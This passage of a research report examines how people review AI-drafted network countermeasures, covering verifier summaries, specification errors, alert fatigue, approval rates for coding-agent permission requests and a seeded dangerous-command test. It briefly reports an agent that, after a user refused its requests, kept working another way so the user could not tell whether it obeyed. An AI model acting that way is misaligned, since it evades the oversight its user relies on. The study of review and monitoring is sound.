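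This account is the most convincing explanation of the mixed results, but it is incomplete. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants treated the presence of evidence as a reason to accept a wrong answer. One wrote that the display "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Evidence is useful only if people examine it, and it can't reveal a criterion that neither they nor the AI has considered.

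### Forming a view before seeing the draft

Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists, to try to make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these with 199 online participants who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a pictured meal. One group saw the AI's suggestion only if they asked for it, another had to answer before seeing it and could then revise, and a third had to wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

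On average, people in these groups followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, but they still followed some that they would have done better without. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a hospital group shouldn't choose a display by its engineers' preferences.

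AI advice can make people less willing to admit that they don't know, which is another reason to have the reviewer think before the draft appears. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people difficult questions, chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong, and always let them decline to answer. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that "I don't know" answers fell from 44 per cent without AI to 3 per cent with it, and correct answers fell from 27 to 9 per cent. The results were similar whether people asked for the advice or it appeared unrequested. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones brought back some of the "I don't know" answers, but far from all.

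Holding the draft is the reviewer's equivalent of answering "I don't know". If the same thing happens in an emergency, an engineer who sees a finished draft may stop noticing that they don't know what else uses the old file-sharing service. The comparison is loose, because declining a quiz question does little harm, while holding a countermeasure lets malware spread. But it suggests that before engineers see the draft, they should note what they don't know as well as what they would block.

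In the invented example's slow attack, each minute of waiting adds 0.1 to the loss per draft, and each percentage point added to the catch rate reduces it by 0.05. Spending an extra minute on forming a view first must raise the catch rate by at least two points to be worthwhile, or by six in the fastest attack. Engineers may also grow attached to their own plan and reject sound drafts more often because they look different. Each percentage point of wrong rejections cancels almost two points of catch rate. If forming a view first took a minute and raised wrong rejections from 5 to 8 per cent, the catch rate would have to rise by about eight points in the slow attack to compensate.

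An improvement of that size is plausible, since Swaroop and colleagues found that people solving puzzles under time pressure were 15 percentage points less likely to follow bad advice if they answered before seeing it. The gain might be much smaller for the duty engineer, whose screen doesn't show all the relevant facts.

The extra minute may not be necessary, because the engineer already needs about three minutes to learn what is happening and could make these notes then if the system hid the draft. If the system alerted the engineer when it first detected the attack, some of those three minutes would overlap with the drafting and verification. The engineer should still be able to open the draft early, because a finished countermeasure shouldn't stay hidden when the malware is already spreading to the second hospital.

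Even then, the engineer would be comparing a rough idea with a polished proposal. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) argues that existing forcing functions explain only the machine's choice and give people no help with the alternatives. It favours support built around several hypotheses instead of one recommendation. Ten minutes isn't long enough to study several countermeasures in full, but an engineer could compare the draft with one prepared response.

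### Two screens for the hospital draft

The two screens below show the same draft for the hospital group, and all the details are invented. The first is built around the AI's reasoning.

| Reasoning screen | |
|---|---|
| Threat | Ransomware is spreading from hospital one through Windows file sharing. |
| Why this countermeasure | The malware depends on file sharing. Blocking that traffic between hospitals will contain the attack, and switching off the old version of the service will remove a known weakness. |
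| Steps completed | Detected the traffic → identified the service → wrote the changes → ran the verifier |
| Verifier | ✓ Pass |
| Decision | Approve / Reject |

The information on this screen is true, but none of it would lead the engineer to the scanners. The second screen's design is inferred from the studies, and nobody has tested it in a crisis.

| Effects screen (inferred design, untested) | |
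|---|---|
| Machines that will lose a connection | 4 unidentified devices in radiology, 8 servers and 31 office computers (from seven days of network logs) |
| What will stop | File sharing between all five hospitals, and the old file-sharing service on every server |
| What will continue | The malware can still spread inside hospital one. |
| Assumptions nobody has checked | The malware has no other route. No medical equipment needs the old service. |
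| Verifier | Passed the four requirements in the specification (open list) |
| How to undo it | Remove the rule and restart the service (four minutes in a test). This won't reverse harm from a delayed scan. |
| Prepared alternative | Cut hospital one off from the other four |
| Decision | Approve / Reject / Hold and call radiology |

The list of machines comes first because it gives the engineer the best chance of catching the fault. It should come straight from the network logs, because the AI might leave the scanners out of its own account for the same reason it overlooked them in the draft. The AI's list of assumptions has the same weakness, since an AI that failed to account for medical equipment wouldn't list an assumption about it. Two participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study were rightly suspicious when the display listed few assumptions or none.

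The effects screen has no green ticks, and it presents both changes as one plan, partly because people who supervise AI agents reject plans more often than single actions. The alternative gives an engineer who dislikes the draft another option. It would avoid most of the damage if the scanners are in other hospitals, but would cut off any scanner or radiologist in hospital one.

An engineer who notices the four radiology devices could probably read the effects screen in a minute and use the two minutes for consultation to ask radiology about them. In a larger network the list might run to thousands of machines, and somebody would have to decide in advance which kinds to put at the top. Seven days of logs would also miss equipment that the hospitals use once a month. Because the screen looks so thorough, an engineer who overlooks the radiology devices might approve the draft with more confidence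 than if they had seen the reasoning screen.

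## Summaries of verifier results: what a pass tells the reviewer

The effects screen shows the verifier's result in a single line, "Passed the four requirements in the specification". How much that line should reassure the engineer depends on what the verifier examined and who wrote the requirements.

### What a pass establishes

A pass means that a stated property holds in a model of the system, under certain assumptions. For the hospital group, the model might be the firewall's list of rules, including the new one, plus a map of which network addresses belong to which hospital. The first requirement then becomes the property that, for every packet (a small unit of network traffic) sent between two hospitals on the file-sharing port, the first matching rule blocks it. The verifier assumes that all traffic between the hospitals goes through this firewall. If someone once ran a cable directly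 between two of the buildings, the property still holds in the model, but the malware still gets across.

Verifiers also differ in how they check a property. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, distinguishes tests, which cover a limited number of inputs, from proofs, which cover all possible inputs. The addresses, ports and protocol number in an ordinary packet take up 104 bits, so a firewall could face about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. Testers might try a few thousand of them, whereas a proof covers them all by reasoning about the firewall's rules. A simulation runs traffic through a software copy of the network to see what happens.

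| Method | What the verifier does with the new rule | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Shows that the rule blocks every possible packet of the stated kind | Anything missing from the model, such as the extra cable |
| Testing | Sends chosen packets through a real firewall | Every packet that nobody chose |
| Simulation | Replays last week's traffic through a software copy | Traffic that didn't occur last week, and anything the copy gets wrong |

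A proof isn't always the best of these. If a fault makes the firewall ignore new rules until someone restarts it, a test on the real device would show this, but a proof about the list of rules would not. Whichever method the verifier uses, it can't report a breach of a requirement that nobody wrote down.

The proof-checking software can also be wrong. In July 2026, the developers of Lean, a widely used language for writing and checking proofs, fixed a bug that let a malicious program get any statement accepted, even a false one (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, 2026). According to skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post quoting the developers, an AI-assisted "disproof" of a famous open conjecture exposed the bug, and a fix was ready an hour after the formal report. A separate checker did not have the same bug, which is a reason to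 run two. For a hospital, though, a misleading pass is much more likely to come from a mistake in the specification than from a bug in the checker.

### How a correct pass cuts off the scanners

The second requirement is to keep patient records reachable from every ward. Before a verifier can check this, somebody has to turn "patient records" into something precise, such as the address of the records server. The scanners' images never go through that server, so the draft passes. But a doctor might well consider a brain scan part of a patient's record, so an engineer who reads the requirement in English could believe it protects the scans, when the version the verifier checked does not.

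Lahiri calls a specification sound if it doesn't reject correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects all incorrect behaviour. The hospital group's specification is incomplete because it accepts a draft that cuts off the scanners.

Unsound specifications are easier to notice. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is 3 or more. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well formed, but it can't be proved, and the failed attempts would lead someone to the mistake. If the hospital group's specification were too strict, the verifier would likewise reject good drafts and somebody would ask why, whereas a specification that was too loose would just produce passes.

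A verifier can correctly pass a different statement from the one the reader has in mind. Among the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, 290 theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but the main statement in its Lean code is a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who saw only "checked in Lean" beside the paper's title would probably assume that the check covered the conjecture.

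If the engineer can trust the verifier, the remaining work is to judge the specification. No software can determine whether the specification requires the right things because, as Lahiri points out, the user is the only authority on what the user wants.

### How well people judge a specification

People are not very good at judging whether a specification is correct. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states something that must be true of a program's result, so it is a very small specification. The programmers recognised 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to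 5 in both cases.

The example with the biggest gap concerned a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion builds the expected answer by keeping each value in the first list that is also in the second list and appears exactly once in the function's result. Suppose the lists are (1, 1, 2) and (1, 4), so the right result is (1). The assertion keeps both 1s from the first list, because 1 appears exactly once in the result. It therefore expects (1, 1) and rejects a program that gave the right answer. The "exactly once" condition counts repeats in the function's result, so it doesn't remove them from the expected answer, although it looks as if it does. Only 10 per cent of the programmers who saw this assertion caught the mistake.

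The correct assertion for the same function requires every returned element to be in both lists, and the result to be sorted without repeats. About 92 per cent recognised it as correct. A program that always returned an empty list would still satisfy it, because an empty list has no elements to break the rule. Kaufman and colleagues count an assertion as correct if it never rejects a right answer, and they asked about completeness separately. Lahiri describes almost the same gap in a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a similar task. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated check then found that it accepted the empty list.

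The missing scanners are a gap of this kind, so the 49 per cent doesn't directly measure how often an engineer would notice them. Ratings of completeness are better evidence. The programmers gave higher ratings to correct assertions that could detect more bugs, but the correlation was only 0.18, so they could tell a thorough specification from a thin one only slightly better than by guessing.

The programmers weren't inclined to accept everything, either. For a function that matches parentheses, 82 per cent caught the incorrect assertion but only 18 per cent recognised the correct one. Ten more programmers thought aloud while judging assertions, and they did best when they could compare an assertion with the written description clause by clause. That method would help the duty engineer if the hospital group had a written description of everything its network has to do, but it has only the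 four lines.

Plain-English explanations made no significant difference overall, but those that left out part of what the assertion required did seem to cause harm. Accuracy was 63 per cent with no explanation and 54 per cent with an incomplete one, while average confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25. The rise in confidence is fairly solid. The fall in accuracy was statistically significant only in a comparison with exact explanations, and only narrowly. Any summary short enough to read in a crisis will leave something out, so the risk applies to every verifier summary.

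Suppose an engineer rejected a draft whenever its specification looked wrong, and judged specifications as well as these programmers judged assertions. The catch rate would be 49 per cent, above the 29.5 per cent at which review broke even in the invented hospital example. But the wrong-rejection rate would be 26 per cent instead of the example's 5, so review would save 2.45 per draft and lose about 3.5. Being more lenient wouldn't make review worthwhile, because even with the best threshold this engineer would save only about 0.3 per draft before subtracting the loss of 1 from waiting.

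The assertions in this experiment came from language models that are now years out of date, and each described one short function. Better models should write fewer bad specifications, but it isn't clear that the remaining errors would be easier to spot. The programmers took an average of 123 seconds when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. At 123 seconds each, the hospital group's four requirements would take about eight of the ten minutes.

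An earlier experiment found the same overconfidence with a task more like network defence. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether a specification, meaning a set of formal rules, would keep a simulated player out of harm in a game of capture the flag and let it complete its task. Average accuracy was 45 per cent. People tended to call specifications valid whether they were or not, and those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

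People do better with concrete cases. Lahiri reports a small study in which 15 professional developers used a tool that showed them example inputs and outputs and asked whether each was what they wanted. The tool chose examples for which the AI's candidate programs gave different outputs. Developers judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time with the tool and 40 per cent without it. For the hospital group, a system could draft several countermeasures and ask about the connections that only some of them would cut. An engineer can answer a question like "Should this device in radiology still be able to send files to hospital three?", or at least pass it on to radiology. Nobody seems to have tried this with firewall rules.

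### Why review and proof find different errors

The clearest evidence on combining human review with proof comes from Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*. They had AI models write Lean specifications for programming problems. Each specification had two forms, one that described a correct answer and one that a computer could run to check an answer. The researchers then tried to prove that the two forms always agree. One of the researchers also compared all 300 specifications in a test set with the original problem descriptions.

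| How the error came to light | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Human review only | 9 |
| Both human review and a proof attempt | 3 |
| Proof attempt only | 2 |

In the nine cases that only the reviewer caught, the researchers had already proved the theorem. The proof was valid, but both forms contained the same misunderstanding of the problem, so they agreed even though both were wrong. The hospital group would be in the same position if someone translated "patient records" into the records server's address and used that translation in two separate checks.

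One of the two errors the reviewer missed came from a missing pair of brackets. The specification contained a line of the form "for every i, i < n → A ↔ B", where → means "implies" and ↔ means "exactly when". A person naturally reads this as "for every i below n, A holds exactly when B does". Lean groups it as "(i < n → A) ↔ B", which made the specification reject every possible answer. The line looks right, so rereading it wouldn't have helped much. The attempt to prove something about it exposed the problem.

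The reviewer found 12 of the 14 known errors and the proof attempts found 5. Some errors probably escaped both, so a specification that passes both may still be wrong. If the two methods had worked independently, the overlap of three would suggest a total of about 20 errors (12 × 5 ÷ 3), about six of them undiscovered. This estimate is very rough and may well be too high, since the two methods seem suited to different kinds of error.

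The reviewer was a researcher with experience in Lean and recorded an error only after producing a test case that exposed it. The duty engineer doesn't have time for this work and probably lacks the training. The hospital group should therefore do both checks before any attack. It could ask radiology, the wards and the laboratory to review the standing specification in an ordinary week, and use software to look for contradictions and misplaced brackets. Only checking what the particular draft affects has to wait for the emergency.

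*Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), a study of specifications for an existing business program, also favours using both. Failed automated checks were more likely to cite a requirement if professional analysts had flagged it, but they also cited 45 per cent of the requirements that the analysts had not flagged. The analysts' audit wasn't exhaustive, so we can't tell how many of these were false alarms.

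No one can review the specification in advance if the AI writes it during the attack along with the draft. Having the AI do so would be tempting, because a four-line specification written last year will fit a novel countermeasure poorly. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement with 903 faulty C programs. Three language models each received the faulty code and a description of what the program should do, but were not told that the code was faulty. Each model then wrote a specification for a verifier to check the code against. A good specification should have made the code fail the check.

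Of the 1,730 specifications that the verifier could read, 185, or about 11 per cent, let the faulty program pass. The researchers' automatic classification labelled 74 of these as too weak to expose the fault. The other 111 appeared to describe what the faulty program did instead of what it should have done. Most of the remaining programs failed verification, but often for reasons unrelated to the real fault. Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a specification that the researchers classed as correct. The models ran without extended reasoning, and current models may do better. Even so, a pass is much weaker evidence that the draft is correct if the specification came from an AI that had already seen the draft.

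### Three summaries of one result

A system can condense a verifier's result into a green tick, a percentage or a scoped statement. A scoped statement lists what the verifier checked, what it assumed and what it didn't cover. The table shows all three formats for the hospital draft, with invented details.

| Summary | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|
| Green tick | ✓ Verified |
| Percentage | 100% of checks passed |
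| Scoped statement: checked | The rule blocks file sharing between all five hospitals. The records server and the emergency department's phones stay reachable. Undoing the change took four minutes in a test. |
| Scoped statement: assumed | All traffic between hospitals goes through this firewall. The malware uses only this service. |
| Scoped statement: not covered | 43 machines used the old service this week, and no requirement mentions them. Four are in radiology. |
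| Scoped statement: counterexample | At 1:52 am, a device in radiology at hospital two sent files to hospital three. The draft would block this. |

A draft that passes has no counterexample to its specification. This counterexample comes from an extra check, which tests whether every connection that worked last week would still work. Any hospital could run this check without thinking of scanners. The draft is bound to fail it, since its purpose is to cut some connections. The engineer has to decide which lost connections are acceptable, and in a big network the software would have to group them first.

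No experiment found so far has compared these three summaries in an emergency, but researchers have tested parts of each. In *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, Carreira, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) added a green "formally verified" icon to certain features of a password manager and had ten people use it. Five explained the icon in terms of formal verification, while the other five took it as a sign of general security, for example, that their passwords were safe. Three thought the icon meant that the whole program was verified, one of them because it appeared in several places. This is weak evidence about engineers, because the study had only ten participants and most had no technical background. But mistaking partial verification for full verification would matter here, because the engineer could take a tick for four requirements as a tick for the whole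 draft.

A percentage can refer to different things. If it is the share of tests that the draft passed, how useful it is as evidence depends on how people chose the tests. After 300 passes in a row on randomly sampled connections, the true failure rate on similar connections could still be about 1 per cent, because a draft with that failure rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 tests (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). If the sample included no connections from radiology, the result is not evidence about radiology.

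A percentage could also be the probability that the draft is sound. In the invented example, 95 per cent of drafts that pass the verifier are sound, and an organisation with good records could display its own figure. The experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues hint that such a figure may help people more than an explanation does. But an average over past drafts may be too optimistic for an unusual one, and it doesn't show the engineer where to look for a fault. A proof can't supply the probability, because it doesn't show how often specifications leave something out.

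The closest thing to a scoped statement that has been tested is the display of requirements and assumptions used by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, which didn't help people catch more errors. One participant said the planning steps and assumptions made sense, "And I feel the results are correct." People can evidently take a list of sensible assumptions as another reason to approve. The display didn't separately list what nobody had checked, which is the part of the scoped statement that would reveal the scanners.

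Explained counterexamples have better support. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation at Bosch* (2023), 13 participants looked for specifications that contradicted each other. Four identified them all from the verifier's raw output, and nine did so with an explained counterexample. Everyone saw the raw output first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

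Showing how the software interpreted each requirement also helps the reviewer. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that translates students' mathematical proofs into Lean and shows, beside each step, how the software interpreted it. They argue that people can trust the verdict only after confirming that the software checked the reasoning they intended. On the hospital screen, this would mean writing "records server" instead of "patient records", as the table does.

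The scoped statement therefore looks the most useful of the three summaries, mainly because of its last two rows, but it also takes the longest to read. An engineer with two minutes for the check should start with what the verifier didn't cover, and a designer could put those rows first.

### When the human check is a check on another check

Some people in the security industry expect human approval to involve much less checking than this. In CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*, Tim Jarrett of the security company Veracode argues that teams should still review and accept AI-written changes. But because AI now writes more code than people can read, he expects a second automated tool, preferably different from the one that wrote the change, to do much of the reviewing. Ninety per cent of the time, the human reviewer might then only ask "did the cross check look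 good?" People would concentrate on the cases where something still looked wrong.

This can be worthwhile. In the invented example, 800 drafts passed the verifier, 40 of them harmful. Suppose a second tool compares each draft with last week's traffic and flags 80, including 30 of the harmful ones. More than a third of the flagged drafts are harmful, and a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of those saves 22.5 per draft and loses only about 1.3. Of the 720 unflagged drafts, 10 are harmful. Even a reviewer who caught all ten would save only 1.4 per draft and lose about 1.5, so careful review of the unflagged drafts would do slightly more harm than good.

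Looking at the cross-check also has some value in itself, because an engineer can confirm within seconds that the verifier ran on the current version of the draft, finished, and used this hospital group's specification. Repeating the verification by hand is usually impractical. Xena's author had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores to confirm that Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem compiled.

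But software can confirm all of those things faster than an engineer can. If the reviewer approves whenever both tools report a pass, the system could apply such drafts automatically, with the same decisions and no wait. The signature would only make the engineer answerable for a judgement they never made. An organisation that wants this arrangement would do better to call it automatic approval and name whoever chose the tools as responsible.

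These favourable figures also depend on the second tool finding what the first one missed. If both work from the same four-line specification, neither can detect the scanners. The second tool's 80 flags would then catch drafts with such hidden faults no more often than chance, and about 36 of the 40 harmful drafts would be among the 720 that the engineer approves without a closer look. A tool that compares drafts with real traffic is a better choice than one that rereads the specification, even if the latter comes from another company.

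Jarrett's ninety per cent refers to software changes in general, many of which resemble earlier ones. Novel countermeasures probably belong mostly in the other ten per cent, because the people who wrote the specification had never seen anything like them. A hospital group could reasonably let a routine firewall change through on two independent passes, but for the 2:10 a.m. draft it should still have someone ask about the four devices in radiology.

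## Records of everyday use: alarm fatigue and habitual approval

A reviewer who must approve a draft in an emergency has usually spent the rest of the year answering routine requests from software. Doctors, programmers and insurance staff answer such requests all day, and records of their decisions show how closely people look at a request after seeing hundreds like it.

### Medication alerts in hospitals

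When a doctor prescribes a drug that could interact badly with another the patient takes, hospital software usually shows an alert. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, combined the results of earlier studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8 per cent of these alerts. The rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent.

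A doctor who overrides an alert is keeping to their own decision, while an engineer who approves a draft is accepting a machine's. In both cases, though, one click lets the action go ahead, and stopping it takes more work.

Many alerts have so little value that staff are right to override them. Pharmaceutical Press describes an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3 per cent) over ten months were clinically appropriate, so a doctor with perfect judgement would have overridden 92.7 per cent. The staff overrode more than 90 per cent, and most of those overrides were correct.

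Doctors also have information that the software lacks. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes software that warned doctors about giving certain painkillers to patients whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. The published counts imply that doctors overrode 60 per cent of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4 per cent when the patient hadn't.

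Other overrides are less sensible. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of overrides. The share that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 per cent, depending on the study and the kind of alert. Only five of the studies looked at harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

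Repetition makes people less likely to respond. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed nearly 1.6 million drug alerts and reminders about recommended care sent to 112 primary care clinicians over three and a half years. With each extra reminder per visit, clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept any given one. At that rate, someone who accepts 20 per cent of reminders at three per visit would accept 14 per cent at four and just under 10 per cent at five. Acceptance also fell by 10 per cent for every five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Some of this fall is reasonable, since a doctor who had a good reason to decline a reminder in March probably still has it in June.

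The evidence on workload is less clear. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept alerts. But they counted patients and visits over a whole year, which would hide the effect of a single busy hour. Hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, however, blamed time pressure and information overload. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. This comparison doesn't show how much other work the nurses had.

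Even alerts that doctors mostly override can be worth having. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, and almost all found that alerts improved prescribing. But a useless review of a countermeasure delays the response to malware by several minutes, much longer than the few seconds a doctor loses on a useless alert.

### Permission requests from a coding agent

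Programmers who use AI agents are more like the duty engineer, because they approve actions that the machine has chosen. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on the user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. The company's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93 per cent.

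About 62 per cent of users had also at some point switched the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Users were much more critical of plans. They rejected 39 per cent of the proposals in which the agent set out how it would do a task. Users may reject a safe plan simply to get a different result, so this figure doesn't measure how often they catch unsafe plans. But it shows that people who approve nearly every command don't approve everything. Plans come up less often than commands, and they contain choices that users are likely to have an opinion about.

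A drafted countermeasure is more like a plan than a single command, which is encouraging. But approving a plan is a safeguard only if the machine then follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took for granted that it would.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic also commissioned a seeded test, in which someone places a known bad item among ordinary ones to see whether the reviewer rejects it. A research company hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester decided.

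Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. An automated check, in which another AI model judges each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent). Anthropic's figures also show how often the testers and the check agreed:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
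| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The column for commands that the check allowed is the most relevant to the duty engineer, who sees only drafts that have passed a verifier. Testers caught 6 of those 116 commands, about 5 per cent, far below the 29.5 per cent at which review breaks even in the invented hospital example. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. The most likely reason for the shortfall is that some commands looked less dangerous than others to both people and software. With only six catches, the true rate could be between about 2 and 11 per cent, but even 11 per cent is below the overall rate of 13.6 per cent.

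Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the research company chose at random when the command would appear. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

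Testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in the session, so fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures. They may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work, not understood the commands, or not cared because none of their own files were at risk.

### How far to trust the figures

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files could disappear, and far less than an engineer defending five hospitals. This may have made them less careful. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

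Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, because it published the figures to justify letting the automated check replace manual approval by default. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but the company decided what to measure and report. It doesn't say how often testers rejected harmless commands, so we can't work out how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones. Real users reject about 3 per cent of all requests. If the testers rejected requests at a similar rate, then after 50 requests they were hardly more likely to reject a dangerous command than any other.

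Some evidence from real work supports this. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. However, users chose the mode and may have used manual approval for riskier jobs.

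In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about deliberate attacks, but accepted that constantly asking people to click "OK" won't keep them safe. He pointed out that the check still missed 11 per cent of the commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems an organisation relies on for its daily work), and the hospital group's draft is such a change.

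### What programmers say they do

The records show what users clicked but not why. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests, then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
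| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain more privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

People probably overestimate how carefully they review requests. Nearly half of the respondents said they read requests carefully, and three-quarters said they look harder at risky ones, yet only about one in seven of Anthropic's testers rejected a clearly dangerous command. The gap is very wide, though the two groups were different people and someone can read a command without seeing the danger in it.

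The interviews suggest how people who start out careful stop checking requests. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but said the requests all looked much the same and "after that, I stopped caring". Another, who still read each request before answering, called the work exhausting. A third, imagining a deadline three hours away, said, "I'm not going to read anything."

Salerno and colleagues conclude that a system shouldn't take repeated approvals as a sign of what the user wants, because they may only reflect tiredness or hurry. Likewise, if an engineer has approved nine drafted countermeasures that block file sharing, the system shouldn't treat this as permission to apply a tenth without asking.

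A rejection can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on in some other way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals. An engineer who rejects a firewall rule because it would cut off the scanners would want the rejection to rule out every other way of cutting them off.

### Doctors who signed denials in batches

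Approvals can become meaningless even when the people giving them aren't tired. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. If the claim didn't match the list, the software marked it for denial, and a company doctor signed the denial.

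According to internal records, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches and didn't open the patients' files. One former doctor said a batch of 50 took about ten seconds. Each month the company sent its doctors a scorecard that showed how fast they had cleared these cases.

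One of the denials was for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. The patient, a physician, appealed, and seven months after the test an independent reviewer read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal, so appeals would have exposed few of its mistakes.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that the process speeds up payment for routine tests and that no one is refused care, because the review happens after treatment. A former executive who helped design the system said it only identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

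Patients sued Cigna. Their insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its process met this requirement. Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, reports that the judge disagreed, writing that the plan's wording didn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". But the judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, before the patients had to prove their allegations, and dismissed some of the claims. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

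The doctors weren't facing an emergency and didn't have to decide within minutes. If the reports are accurate, they didn't check because the company had designed the job so that they didn't need to. A hospital group could end up in the same position if it scored its engineers on how quickly they cleared drafts.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

At 1.2 seconds per claim, nobody could have read the files. An approval rate of 97 per cent is much weaker evidence of carelessness, because most requests from a good system should be approved. Anthropic accepts that most of its permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If 99 in every 100 requests were harmless, a user who checked each one carefully would still approve 99 per cent of them.

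A careful reviewer and a careless one can have almost the same approval rate. In the invented hospital example, 5 per cent of the drafts that reach the engineer are harmful. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of those and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound drafts will approve about 92 per cent of all drafts. A reviewer who catches 14 per cent, with the same rate of wrong rejections, will approve about 95 per cent. Detecting this difference reliably would require each reviewer to judge roughly 1,800 drafts, and a hospital group might not see that many in decades.

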